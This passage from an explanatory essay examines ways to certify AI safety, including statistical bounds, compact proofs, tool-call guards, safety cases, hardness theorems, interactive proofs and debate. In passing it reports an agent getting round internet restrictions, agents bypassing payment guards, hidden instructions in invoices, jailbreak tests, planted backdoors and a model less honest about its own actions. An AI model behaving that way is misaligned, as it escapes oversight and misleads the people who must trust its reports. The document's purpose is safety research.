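Conformal methods take the lower limit from the test results instead of fixing it in advance. Suppose an agent has completed n test runs, and the next run comes from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the next one is worse than all n tests is at most 1/(n + 1). After 999 tests, the next run therefore has at least a 99.9% chance of a utility at least as high as the lowest one so far. This requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of the distribution. But the guarantee covers only a single future run, and over many runs the utility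 will probably fall below the limit.

Scenario methods cover a policy that someone has designed using the same samples that serve as its tests. Suppose the policy has m adjustable numbers, and a convex optimisation program chooses them so that the policy meets its floor in all n sampled environments. The chance that its failure probability exceeds ε is then at most

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where i runs from 0 to m − 1. For m = 1, this is (1 − ε)ⁿ, as for a fixed policy. For m = 10, excluding a failure probability of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 1,570 samples instead of 299. The additional samples make up for the risk that the policy fits the sampled environments particularly well. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. A developer can keep some environments out of training and use them to test the finished network.

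### A different distribution

All these probabilities refer to the distribution that produced the tests. If conditions change so that no environment becomes more than c times as likely as before, the failure probability can rise by at most a factor of c. In the example with the dip, suppose 10% of the values of x now fall between 0.2995 and 0.3005, which makes values in that interval 100 times as likely as before. The failure probability then rises from 0.01% to 1%. If an adversary chooses x, the failure probability rises to 100%.

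Even a harmless change of wording can greatly change how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each of their questions 25 times, without trying to get around any safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rephrasing. Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that test queries and users' queries come from the same distribution, which excludes users who adapt their requests to the model's answers.

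One response, suggested by Wu and Hilton, is to test on a distribution much broader than the expected one, giving at least a small probability to every input the model might receive in deployment. They have in mind a model that behaves well in training but differently once it detects that it has been deployed. The tester would then estimate whether a catastrophic output has any noticeable probability, defining catastrophe so strictly that the model couldn't cause one by accident.

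However, a broader distribution makes each particular failure rarer. If all N inputs are equally likely and the agent fails on one of them, its failure probability is 1/N. Ruling out such a failure with 95% confidence takes about 3N independent random tests, three times as many as trying every input once.

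## What guarantees exist for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads a task, writes a request to a tool, such as a program that sends emails or runs code, then reads the result and continues until it signals that the task is finished. Researchers have proved exact guarantees only for tiny transformers. For full-size models, they have statistical guarantees about particular kinds of prompt and proofs about which tool calls a separate program will allow.

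### Why the earlier methods don't transfer

An agent that reads web pages and emails can receive almost any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens. The aircraft networks in ACAS Xu also have a vast range of inputs, but they are easier to verify because those inputs form a box, which a ReLU network divides into pieces on which it is linear. Text has no such geometry, and adding the single token "not" to a request can reverse its meaning.

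A verifier needs the utility as a formula, and nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply. Testers usually ask people or another language model to judge the result, so a proof would be about the judge's verdict. A closed-loop proof would also need a model of everything the tools can affect, which may include other companies' software and the people who read the agent's emails.

Finally, the networks are too big. GPT-3 has 2.5 million times as many parameters as the vision transformers that often defeated the best verifier.

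### Compact proofs

The strongest results concern transformers small enough to reverse-engineer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters.

The aim was to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that it gets right. Each input is four numbers with 64 possible values each, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. Running the model on all of them proves a bound, but adding a fifth number to each input would make that proof more than 64 times as long. A compact proof is a shorter calculation whose result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the model's weights are. The result is close to the true accuracy only if the model works roughly as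 the researchers think it does.

Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow. The models give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number 3 larger than another gets about 40 times as much.

The proof can therefore skip most inputs. For example, in the input 5, 40, 12, 9, the largest number is 40 and the last is 9. Because attention produces a weighted average, the model is guaranteed to get this input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, which contain 40, 9 and at most one of the other two numbers. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

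| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the trick explained below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path from input to output | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
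| The same, with a cruder limit on the resulting error | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the bound it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the bound by 25 more percentage points.

As in interval propagation, much of that loss comes from adding worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part contributes 10 if y = 0 and 0 if y = 1, while the other contributes within 1 of 0 if y = 0 and within 1 of 10 if y = 1. Their sum is never below 9, but adding their separate minimums gives −1. Moving the second part's average for each y into the first part avoids this. The first part is then always 10 and the second is at least −1, so the bound is 9. This doubled the certified accuracy in the proofs.

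Even the best of these bounds applies only to average accuracy. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows almost 790,000 wrong answers. The models actually get about 13,000 inputs wrong on average, so a typical one doesn't meet a minimum that requires the right answer every time.

### Why compact proofs haven't scaled

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. To shorten a proof further, they replaced each of several weight matrices with a simple approximation. Each approximation was close, but a proof has to cover the case where the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. One alternative to proof could be heuristic estimates of typical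 behaviour, which the Alignment Research Center uses for rare outputs.

A better understanding of a network can help prove bounds on its accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The networks are nearly symmetric, meaning that in a perfectly symmetric version, the correct answer would outscore the closest wrong answer by the same margin on every input. The proof computes that margin and then bounds how far the real network departs from the symmetric version. The real network's answer is correct on every input where the departure is too small to overturn the margin. This method was three times as fast as trying every input, and it proved an accuracy of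 at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same networks gave no useful bound.

In both studies, people had to work out a proof by hand for each type of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activations in all of a model's layers as combinations of the same features. In principle, one general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. If εₗ is the largest error in the description of layer l, then

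εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l),

where Kₗ limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound reaches 295 after ten layers. The method gave informative bounds for single layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but none for the whole model.

Other recent work makes narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check statements about circuits, the parts of a network that perform one task. For instance, it checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple reference program on every input in a stated set. The paper explicitly doesn't aim to verify whole language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a transformer by a machine with finitely many states, then tests whether the two agree. If they pass, one can reason about the simpler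 machine, even without access to the transformer's weights. The formal guarantee covers only a restricted type of transformer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) still described work on proofs from interpretability as confined to small models.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

For full-size models, researchers can choose a distribution of prompts, sample from it and compute a confidence interval, as with any black-box test. *Lumos* (2025) reports such intervals for two fairly small language models. For each of ten prompts, it samples 50 jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get round a model's safety training, and bounds the probability of a safe response:

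| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 0 | 60–100% | 79–100% |
| Prompt 3 | 4–95% | 54–100% |
| Prompt 4 | 0–56% | 0–21% |
| Average of all ten | 39–90% | 52–76% |

These intervals give stronger evidence of failure than of safety. On prompt 4, Qwen responds unsafely at least 79% of the time. On prompt 0, its failure rate could be anywhere from zero to one in five. This is partly because the sample is small. Even 50 safe responses out of 50 would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence.

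For a single prompt, a program can bound the chance of harm without sampling error. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the exact probability of that answer. If the program finds harmful answers with a total probability of 3% and harmless ones with a total of 60%, the chance of harm is between 3% and 40%. *BEAVER* (2025) computes such bounds for each prompt and then samples 300 prompts per task. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in its privacy test are risky for each of five models. Raising the confidence to 99% lowers such figures by only one or two percentage points.

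This is a lower limit on the risk, since BEAVER counts any prompt it can't settle as not risky. It can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. The same is true of the method in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). Ordinary sampling from a well-behaved model usually finds no harmful answers, so the lower limit is zero. The method steers the model towards harmful answers, which raises the lower limit while keeping it valid. Neither method can prove a utility floor, because that requires an upper limit on the risk.

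*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts randomised smoothing to text to certify that a detector will still recognise a harmful prompt after an attacker changes a limited number of tokens or adds a limited suffix. Each prompt takes a million samples, and the full set of certificates for 50 prompts takes about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. The confidence is 99% for each prompt, so the confidence that all 50 certificates are right could be as low as 50%. The guarantee does not cover a harmful request written in completely different words.

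For an agent, one sample is a whole task. If each task lasts an hour, the 299 passes needed to exclude a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence take more than 12 days. The tasks and the state of the files and websites involved must also resemble what the agent will encounter in use.

### Guards on tool calls

A guard is a program that sits between the model and its tools and checks each call against a formal rule. It's a kind of shield, and its proof doesn't depend on the model either.

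Suppose an agent pays invoices. The guard keeps a running total s of the pounds spent and allows a payment of £a only if the recipient is on an approved list and s + a ≤ 1,000. The total starts at 0 and every allowed payment leaves it at or below 1,000, so "s ≤ 1,000" is an inductive invariant. The agent therefore can never spend more than £1,000, whichever model it uses and even if someone hides instructions in an invoice.

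But the agent may still pay the wrong supplier on the list, or pay the right one twice. An agent that pays nobody also satisfies the rule, like the parked delivery robot. To rule out these failures, the guard would have to check which invoices are genuine, which is most of the agent's job.

The proof also assumes that the agent has no other way to make payments. If it can run code on a computer that stores the bank password, it can bypass the guard, even if the guard correctly blocks the route it covers. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* describes a similar case at OpenAI in September 2026, when an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

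*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives an example where we can work out exactly what a guard excludes. The agent repairs a small program with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The program combines the first two inputs with one operator, the last two with another, and the two results with a third. Each operator can be AND, OR or XOR (which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1). All three start as AND, and the guard lets the agent change only the first two operators.

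Suppose the repaired program should compute "(v₁ and v₂) or (v₃ and v₄)". For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 the correct output is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all output 0 when both inputs are 0, so the second operator outputs 0, and so does the final AND. No agent can complete this repair under the guard.

The guard permits nine programs, and removing it permits 27. For a version with eight inputs, the numbers are 81 and 2,187. They don't indicate how quickly an agent will find the right program. With eight inputs and no restrictions, a search that tried programs in a fixed order needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average. One that remembered the failing inputs the checker reported needed about ten. (Both are simple search procedures, not language models.)

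### What a checker's acceptance establishes

Lu's checker runs the repaired program on every possible input and compares the outputs with a complete table of right answers, so any program it accepts is correct. Most tasks have no such table, and acceptance then shows only that the result passed the check. For each of these tasks, someone has to justify the separate claim that the check is sound, meaning that everything it accepts is correct.

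Soundness is hardest to justify when the checker is a language model. Lu considers checkers that answer partly at random and requires that, for any given submission, the chance of acceptance is either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. A majority vote over N independent checks then gives the wrong verdict with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is below 1% for N = 83. However, "wrong" here means different from the checker's usual verdict, so if a checker accepts a particular bad answer 90% of the time, a majority vote will almost always accept it too. Repeated calls to one model may also share the same mistakes, so the checks may not be independent.

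Submitting many answers raises the chance that a wrong one will pass, just as testing many versions of an agent does for a bad version.

Lu also distinguishes the tasks that have an acceptable solution within the agent's permissions from those the agent actually solves. If an agent rewrites itself, a higher score on the same checker doesn't prove that it will do better in deployment. Lu's conditions for that conclusion include fresh tests of both the old and new versions and a separately justified allowance for differences between testing and deployment.

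### How far measured reliability is from a floor

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents on software and research tasks that have automatic or well-defined scoring. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put this at at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only about three hours.

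Requiring higher reliability would shorten the time horizon much further. If the odds of success follow a power law in task length, and the two horizons are exactly 16 hours and three hours, the horizon is about four minutes at 99% success and 14 seconds at 99.9%. These numbers are only a rough illustration because they extrapolate far beyond METR's data.

Even a time horizon at 99.9% success would not guarantee a minimum utility, because it describes an average over METR's tasks. An agent that averages 80% on three-hour tasks might always succeed at some kinds and always fail at others. METR's figures are very useful for deciding what to delegate when someone will check the result, but much less useful when one bad run could do serious damage.

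### What developers offer instead of proof

Developers have begun to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes extending the idea to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI training can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

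OpenAI's guidelines mostly concern safeguards and procedures. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should review training data, attack their own sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to find gaps, keep records that agents can't alter, and monitor agents with a system that can pause a run automatically. They should also track whether models recognise tests, because a bound drawn from tests is weaker if the model can tell them from real use. The Chinese news site IT之家 adds in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run.

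A safety case can include proofs, but its conclusion also depends on test results, expert judgement and the claim that the list of risks is complete. A small program can't check all of these. thezvi calls OpenAI's list good and far better than current practice, but he worries about relying on an enumeration of risks and doesn't think that following the list in full would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a successful block doesn't change what the attempt shows about the policy.

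Evidence of failure is easier to act on. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. It also said that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment (a model's tendency to act as people intend) to prevent harm. The company therefore depends heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access during training.

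OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every developer be required to show adequate safeguards before its models cross agreed capability thresholds, the Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first threshold, they suggest criteria based on how well people can monitor a model. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published for its own models because they come from internal code.

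## Do the hardness results rule out certifying advanced AI?

Developers of language-model agents rely on tests and safety cases because they can prove very little about such large models. Some researchers argue that this can't change because theorems of computer science rule out safety proofs for advanced AI. Most of the theorems they cite are correct but apply to verifiers that must handle every possible system, whereas a developer only has to certify one.

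### Rice's theorem and finite hardware

Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the broadest case. It treats an AI system as an arbitrary computer program with no limit on its inputs, and starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

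No algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent is safe. Suppose we want to know whether some program M ever stops. We could build an agent that runs M internally and does something harmful if M stops. This agent is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a verifier that gave the correct answer for every agent would solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and that a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some agents may therefore be safe even though their safety can't be proved from the chosen axioms.

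Gumbau Mezquita argues that certification remains hard even though real computers are finite, citing a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem states that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof describes a computer's run as a grid, with time along one side and memory along the other. A finite grid can satisfy the description exactly when the computer stops. If each finite structure stands for a possible hardware configuration, no algorithm can decide for every safety requirement whether it holds on every configuration.

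Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search gives the answer for one fixed configuration, but points out that the problem is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast.

### From "every system" to "this system"

That conclusion still allows a verifier to be sound and fast if it sometimes returns "unknown". Many of the tools in the verification competition work this way under a time limit. A regulator could likewise refuse every system submitted without a proof, though this would also reject some safe systems.

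Developers can also choose what they submit. They could put every program behind a guard that replaces forbidden outputs with harmless ones. Rice's theorem applies to the program inside, but the proof only has to cover the guard.

A problem can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases, so undecidability doesn't apply to whether one safeguard works on one system. That question has a fixed answer, so one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", gets it right. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) states a theorem that, for any system capable of causing a catastrophe, it is undecidable whether a given safeguard works, which can't be literally true of a single system and safeguard.

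We might still be unable to prove which answer is right. For example, an agent could search for a contradiction in the axioms of mathematics and do harm if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the agent is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem we can't prove this from those axioms. So there are individual systems we can't certify. But nobody has a reason to deploy this one, and a developer who can't find a proof for an agent can change the agent.

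This freedom is valuable only if some of the systems we can certify are also useful. The parked delivery robot is easy to certify but makes no deliveries. The theorems of Rice, Gödel and Trakhtenbrot don't settle whether a highly capable agent can be certified. Today's verifiers can handle only small networks, which is a better reason for doubt than any of these theorems.

### Systems that change themselves

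A certificate covers only the system that someone checked, and an advanced AI might rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents this by a rule Φ that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). He assumes that:

- programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike
- a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor
- at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

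Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can tell in advance whether a system known to be safe will stay safe after its next change, but his own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the change Φ makes it give no output for any input except 0. The changed program is never safe, so if we know the original is safe, we also know it won't stay safe. The undecidable question is whether the original program was safe.

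The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and its successor does this only if the original program stops on input 1. Knowing that the original is safe then doesn't help, because predicting whether the successor is safe means solving the halting problem.

Developers can restrict the rule as well as choose the system. They could allow a change only if a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version meets the utility floor and leaves the checker in place. By induction, every later version also meets the floor. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, usually called proof-carrying code, and notes that it prevents the system from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

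He also claims that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour stops changing. The guard that limits an agent's spending to £1,000 is a counterexample, because the limit would still hold even if the agent's owner replaced its model every day.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second AI to supervise the first doesn't solve the problem. A supervisor that can understand everything the first AI does must be just as general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on. He accepts that a weaker supervisor could be verified, but argues that it would miss violations, because any verifier that finishes can inspect only finitely many of a system's behaviours. This is true of black-box tests, but a verifier that reads the system's code or weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the hand proof for the running example did by evaluating the utility at four points. If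 the supervised AI has to supply the proof, the supervisor can be a small, fixed program that checks it.

### The alignment trap

Yao's main argument is that as AI becomes more capable, its failures do more damage, so the error rate ε that society will tolerate approaches zero, while the systems become harder to verify. He calls the gap between the error rates we can check (above about 1%) and those we need (below one in a million) the "death valley" of safety requirements.

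The theorem concerns policies that can compute any logical formula with m variables. Yao's proof uses a policy that reads m bits and fails exactly when they make a given formula false, so deciding whether the policy never fails is coNP-complete. If it does fail, it fails on at least a 2⁻ᵐ fraction of its inputs, so deciding whether its error rate is at most some ε below 2⁻ᵐ is the same problem.

Yao then applies this result to fixed tolerances such as 10⁻⁹, for any sufficiently complex system. But 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as m grows, so the proof covers a fixed tolerance only for simple systems. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is below 2⁻ᵐ only up to m = 29, which means at most 537 million inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. For m = 100, the proof covers only tolerances below about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

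A small change to the construction shows that an exact answer can be hard to get even for a fixed tolerance. Let the tolerance ε be 2⁻³⁰, just under one in a billion, and give the policy 30 extra input bits. The policy always fails if the extra bits are all 1, which happens for exactly 2⁻³⁰ of the inputs. If they are all 0, it fails whenever the formula is false. It succeeds on all other inputs. Its error rate is at most 2⁻³⁰ exactly when the formula is always true, so deciding this is coNP-hard. But with 100 variables, the error rate may exceed 2⁻³⁰ by only 2⁻¹³⁰. The problem is hard because it requires telling such close rates apart, which no engineer needs to do.

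Distinguishing an error rate of ε from 2ε is much easier if we can sample from the distribution of inputs. The number of tests needed is proportional to (1/ε)·log(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. For ε = 10⁻⁶, a tester can run 20 million tests and call the rate low if there are at most 28 failures. If the true rate is either 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁶, this verdict is right more than 95% of the time, however complex the policy is. For ε = 10⁻⁹, the same accuracy takes 20 billion tests. That may be impractical, but the obstacle is the number of tests, not coNP-completeness.

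Yao anticipates the objection that the worst case is too pessimistic. He replies that a capable system with the wrong goals will seek out rare situations, so its average behaviour is a poor guide. That is a good reason to distrust sampling, but it means the agent must have no failures at all, and checking this was already known to be coNP-hard for small ReLU networks. Like the earlier result, this hardness result applies to verifiers that must handle every policy.

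Cryptographic results, including one that Yao sketches, show that someone can plant failures in a model so that no efficient test will find them. Tests are therefore weak evidence about a model from an untrusted source. A proof about a guard still holds, because it doesn't depend on the model.

Some of Yao's other theorems are wrong as stated. One is that the weights of robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, meaning that randomly chosen weights would be safe with probability zero. But the agent in the running example meets its floor for every value of the weight w up to 3. If an agent clears its floor by a margin, a small enough change to its weights can't use up that margin, but the proof assumes that it can. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) also had an error rate of at most 1%.

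Another theorem is that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy remains unsafe whichever technique one applies. The theorem is false if inaction is safe and the list includes replacing the policy with one that does nothing. Yao wrote in 2025 that a computer-checked version of his core theorems was in progress, and writing it should expose errors like these.

### The cost of agreeing on values

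*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each agent has its own initial beliefs. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores for each objective differ by at most ε.

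Nayebi proves that in some cases this takes at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. For 1,000 objectives, 10 agents and ε = 0.01, that is about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, apart from a constant factor. The bound becomes a real obstacle only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective. Nayebi concludes that developers should align AI to a small set of values and not to all human values.

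A stronger bound also grows with the number of states, D. It holds when each bit of a message changes an agent's beliefs only gradually and the agents first work out shared starting beliefs in a particular way. He constructs a case, with one rare event, in which agents that learn about each other by sampling need a number of samples that grows exponentially with D.

Nayebi's theorems concern the effort needed to reach agreement, not the effort needed to check a given agent against a given floor. A certificate needs a utility function that people have already settled on, so the theorems are more relevant to the difficulty of writing the specification than to the difficulty of proving that an agent meets it. Agreement among agents also doesn't guarantee that they are right.

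In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) studies corrigible agents, which let people correct them and shut them down. He proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent is still safe after someone has hacked it. In his summary of both papers, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, he adds that safety over a fixed number of steps can be checked in randomised polynomial time, and recommends repeating such checks. Checking even one pass through a ReLU network for all inputs is coNP-complete, so a fast check of this kind presumably has to accept a small error rate over known situations.

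### Help from an untrusted prover

If every agent that meets its floor had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which few experts expect. This limit applies to written proofs that a verifier only reads. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover random questions and accepts a tiny chance of being fooled. A polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in PSPACE this way (the theorem IP = PSPACE). The prover may have unlimited computing power, and the verifier doesn't have to trust it. PSPACE contains coNP, so the verifier can also check the claim that a ReLU network never falls below its floor.

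The verifier can catch a prover who falsely claims that an agent never fails. Suppose that two settings, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and that the agent fails only when both are 1. The product ab is then 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the prover is claiming that ab adds up to 0 over the four combinations. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only remainders after division by 101 count.

1. The verifier requests the sum over b as a formula in a. The true formula is a·0 + a·1 = a, but its values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 1 and would reveal the failure. The prover has to send something else, such as the constant 0.
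2. The verifier picks a random number r from 0 to 100 and sets a = r. The prover must now defend the claim that r·0 + r·1 = 0, which is false unless r happens to be 0.
3. The verifier requests the remaining formula in b. The true one is rb, and the prover again has to send a different line.
4. The verifier picks a random number s, works out rs itself and compares this with the prover's line at b = s. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so the lie almost always comes out.

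The chance of fooling the verifier is at most 2/101, or about 2%. With 100 settings, the verifier needs about 100 rounds of questions instead of 2¹⁰⁰ runs of the agent, and a larger modulus makes the chance of error negligible. This chance comes from the verifier's random numbers, not from a distribution of environments. If the claim holds, it holds for every combination of settings, including one that an adversary picks.

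However, an honest prover may have far too much work to do. In this protocol it adds up the results for all the settings, and no AI system can do that for 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Interaction helps a verifier check a proof that is too long to read, but the prover still has to find the proof without that help. For a real agent, the prover would have to exploit some structure that makes that agent easy to understand.

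### Debate and self-proving models

AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and coauthors proposed in 2018, replaces the single prover with two AI systems that argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Suppose they disagree about the result of a deterministic computation with a billion steps. One debater states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point, and the other chooses which half to dispute. After 30 such rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. With perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE.

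*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) sets out assumptions that the guarantee depends on. The question has to be mathematically precise, and the judge has to be correct and unbiased. The theorem IP = PSPACE also no longer applies if the debaters can only consult human judgement as a black box. The example with two settings shows why, since the verifier had to evaluate the formula ab at random numbers such as 37, and nobody can say how a person would judge a situation where a setting that can only be 0 or 1 equals 37.

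Later work on debate requires the AI prover to be efficient too, so that a person can judge an honest argument in polynomial time. Nayebi objects that this leaves out many tasks for which an AI can find a good strategy but can't produce a record short enough for people to check. Debate also depends on the opponent finding any mistake in a false claim, since a judge who hears no objection will accept it.

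A self-proving model applies the idea of an untrusted prover to single answers. It is trained to prove each answer to a fixed verifier. Suppose it outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, along with the equation 3·30 − 84 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. The equation shows that any common divisor of 84 and 30 must divide 6, so none can be larger.

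The model may fail to prove its answer for some inputs, and testing can estimate how often. But the verifier here never accepts a wrong answer (an interactive proof would leave a tiny chance of error). If the system does nothing whenever a proof fails, and doing nothing is acceptable, then it never falls below a minimum utility on any input, even though nobody has verified the network. However, the verifier needs an exact definition of a right answer, which most tasks for language models lack.

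### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues' programme for guaranteed safe AI would use a specification, a world model and a verifier to certify advanced systems in general. The certificate could be an absolute proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

Dickson objected in 2024 that most of the difficulty lies in producing the world model and the specification. For example, a proof that an AI's medical advice harms no patient would need a model of how patients' bodies respond and whether they follow the advice, which a faster verifier wouldn't supply. The hardness theorems support the objection indirectly, since they take the minimum utility and the environment as given and so leave out the work of specifying them.

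Supporters can reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world. They can also point out that a rough model is enough if it includes everything that might happen, as with shields, although a model that allows for too much may leave no policy that guarantees the minimum utility. Another reply is to start with environments whose rules people have already written down. For example, a program's behaviour follows from the definition of its programming language, so the world model is mostly finished before the proof begins. This last reply seems the better answer to Dickson, although it gives up the claim to cover AI in general for now.

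ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, began its *Safeguarded AI* programme with £59 million and the aim of producing quantitative safety guarantees. Dalrymple led it at first. The programme's Technical Area 1 was to build a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking ARIA's planned proof certificates. Technical Area 2 was to develop the machine learning that the method needs.

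In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped selecting a team for the second phase of Technical Area 2 shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders had come to expect ordinary progress in frontier models to soon provide many of the necessary capabilities. ARIA put more effort into Technical Area 1 instead. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and the programme is shifting towards applications, probably in cybersecurity and microelectronics first.

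ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In September 2026, ARIA opened another call for proposals, which runs until 31 October.

AI can already help with proofs of this kind. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system helped prove several cryptographic guarantees of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project. It found no new flaws in the parts it checked, and it correctly identified known flaws in older versions. People provided input and reviewed the work at key stages. The proofs cover software that people wrote, not the AI itself.
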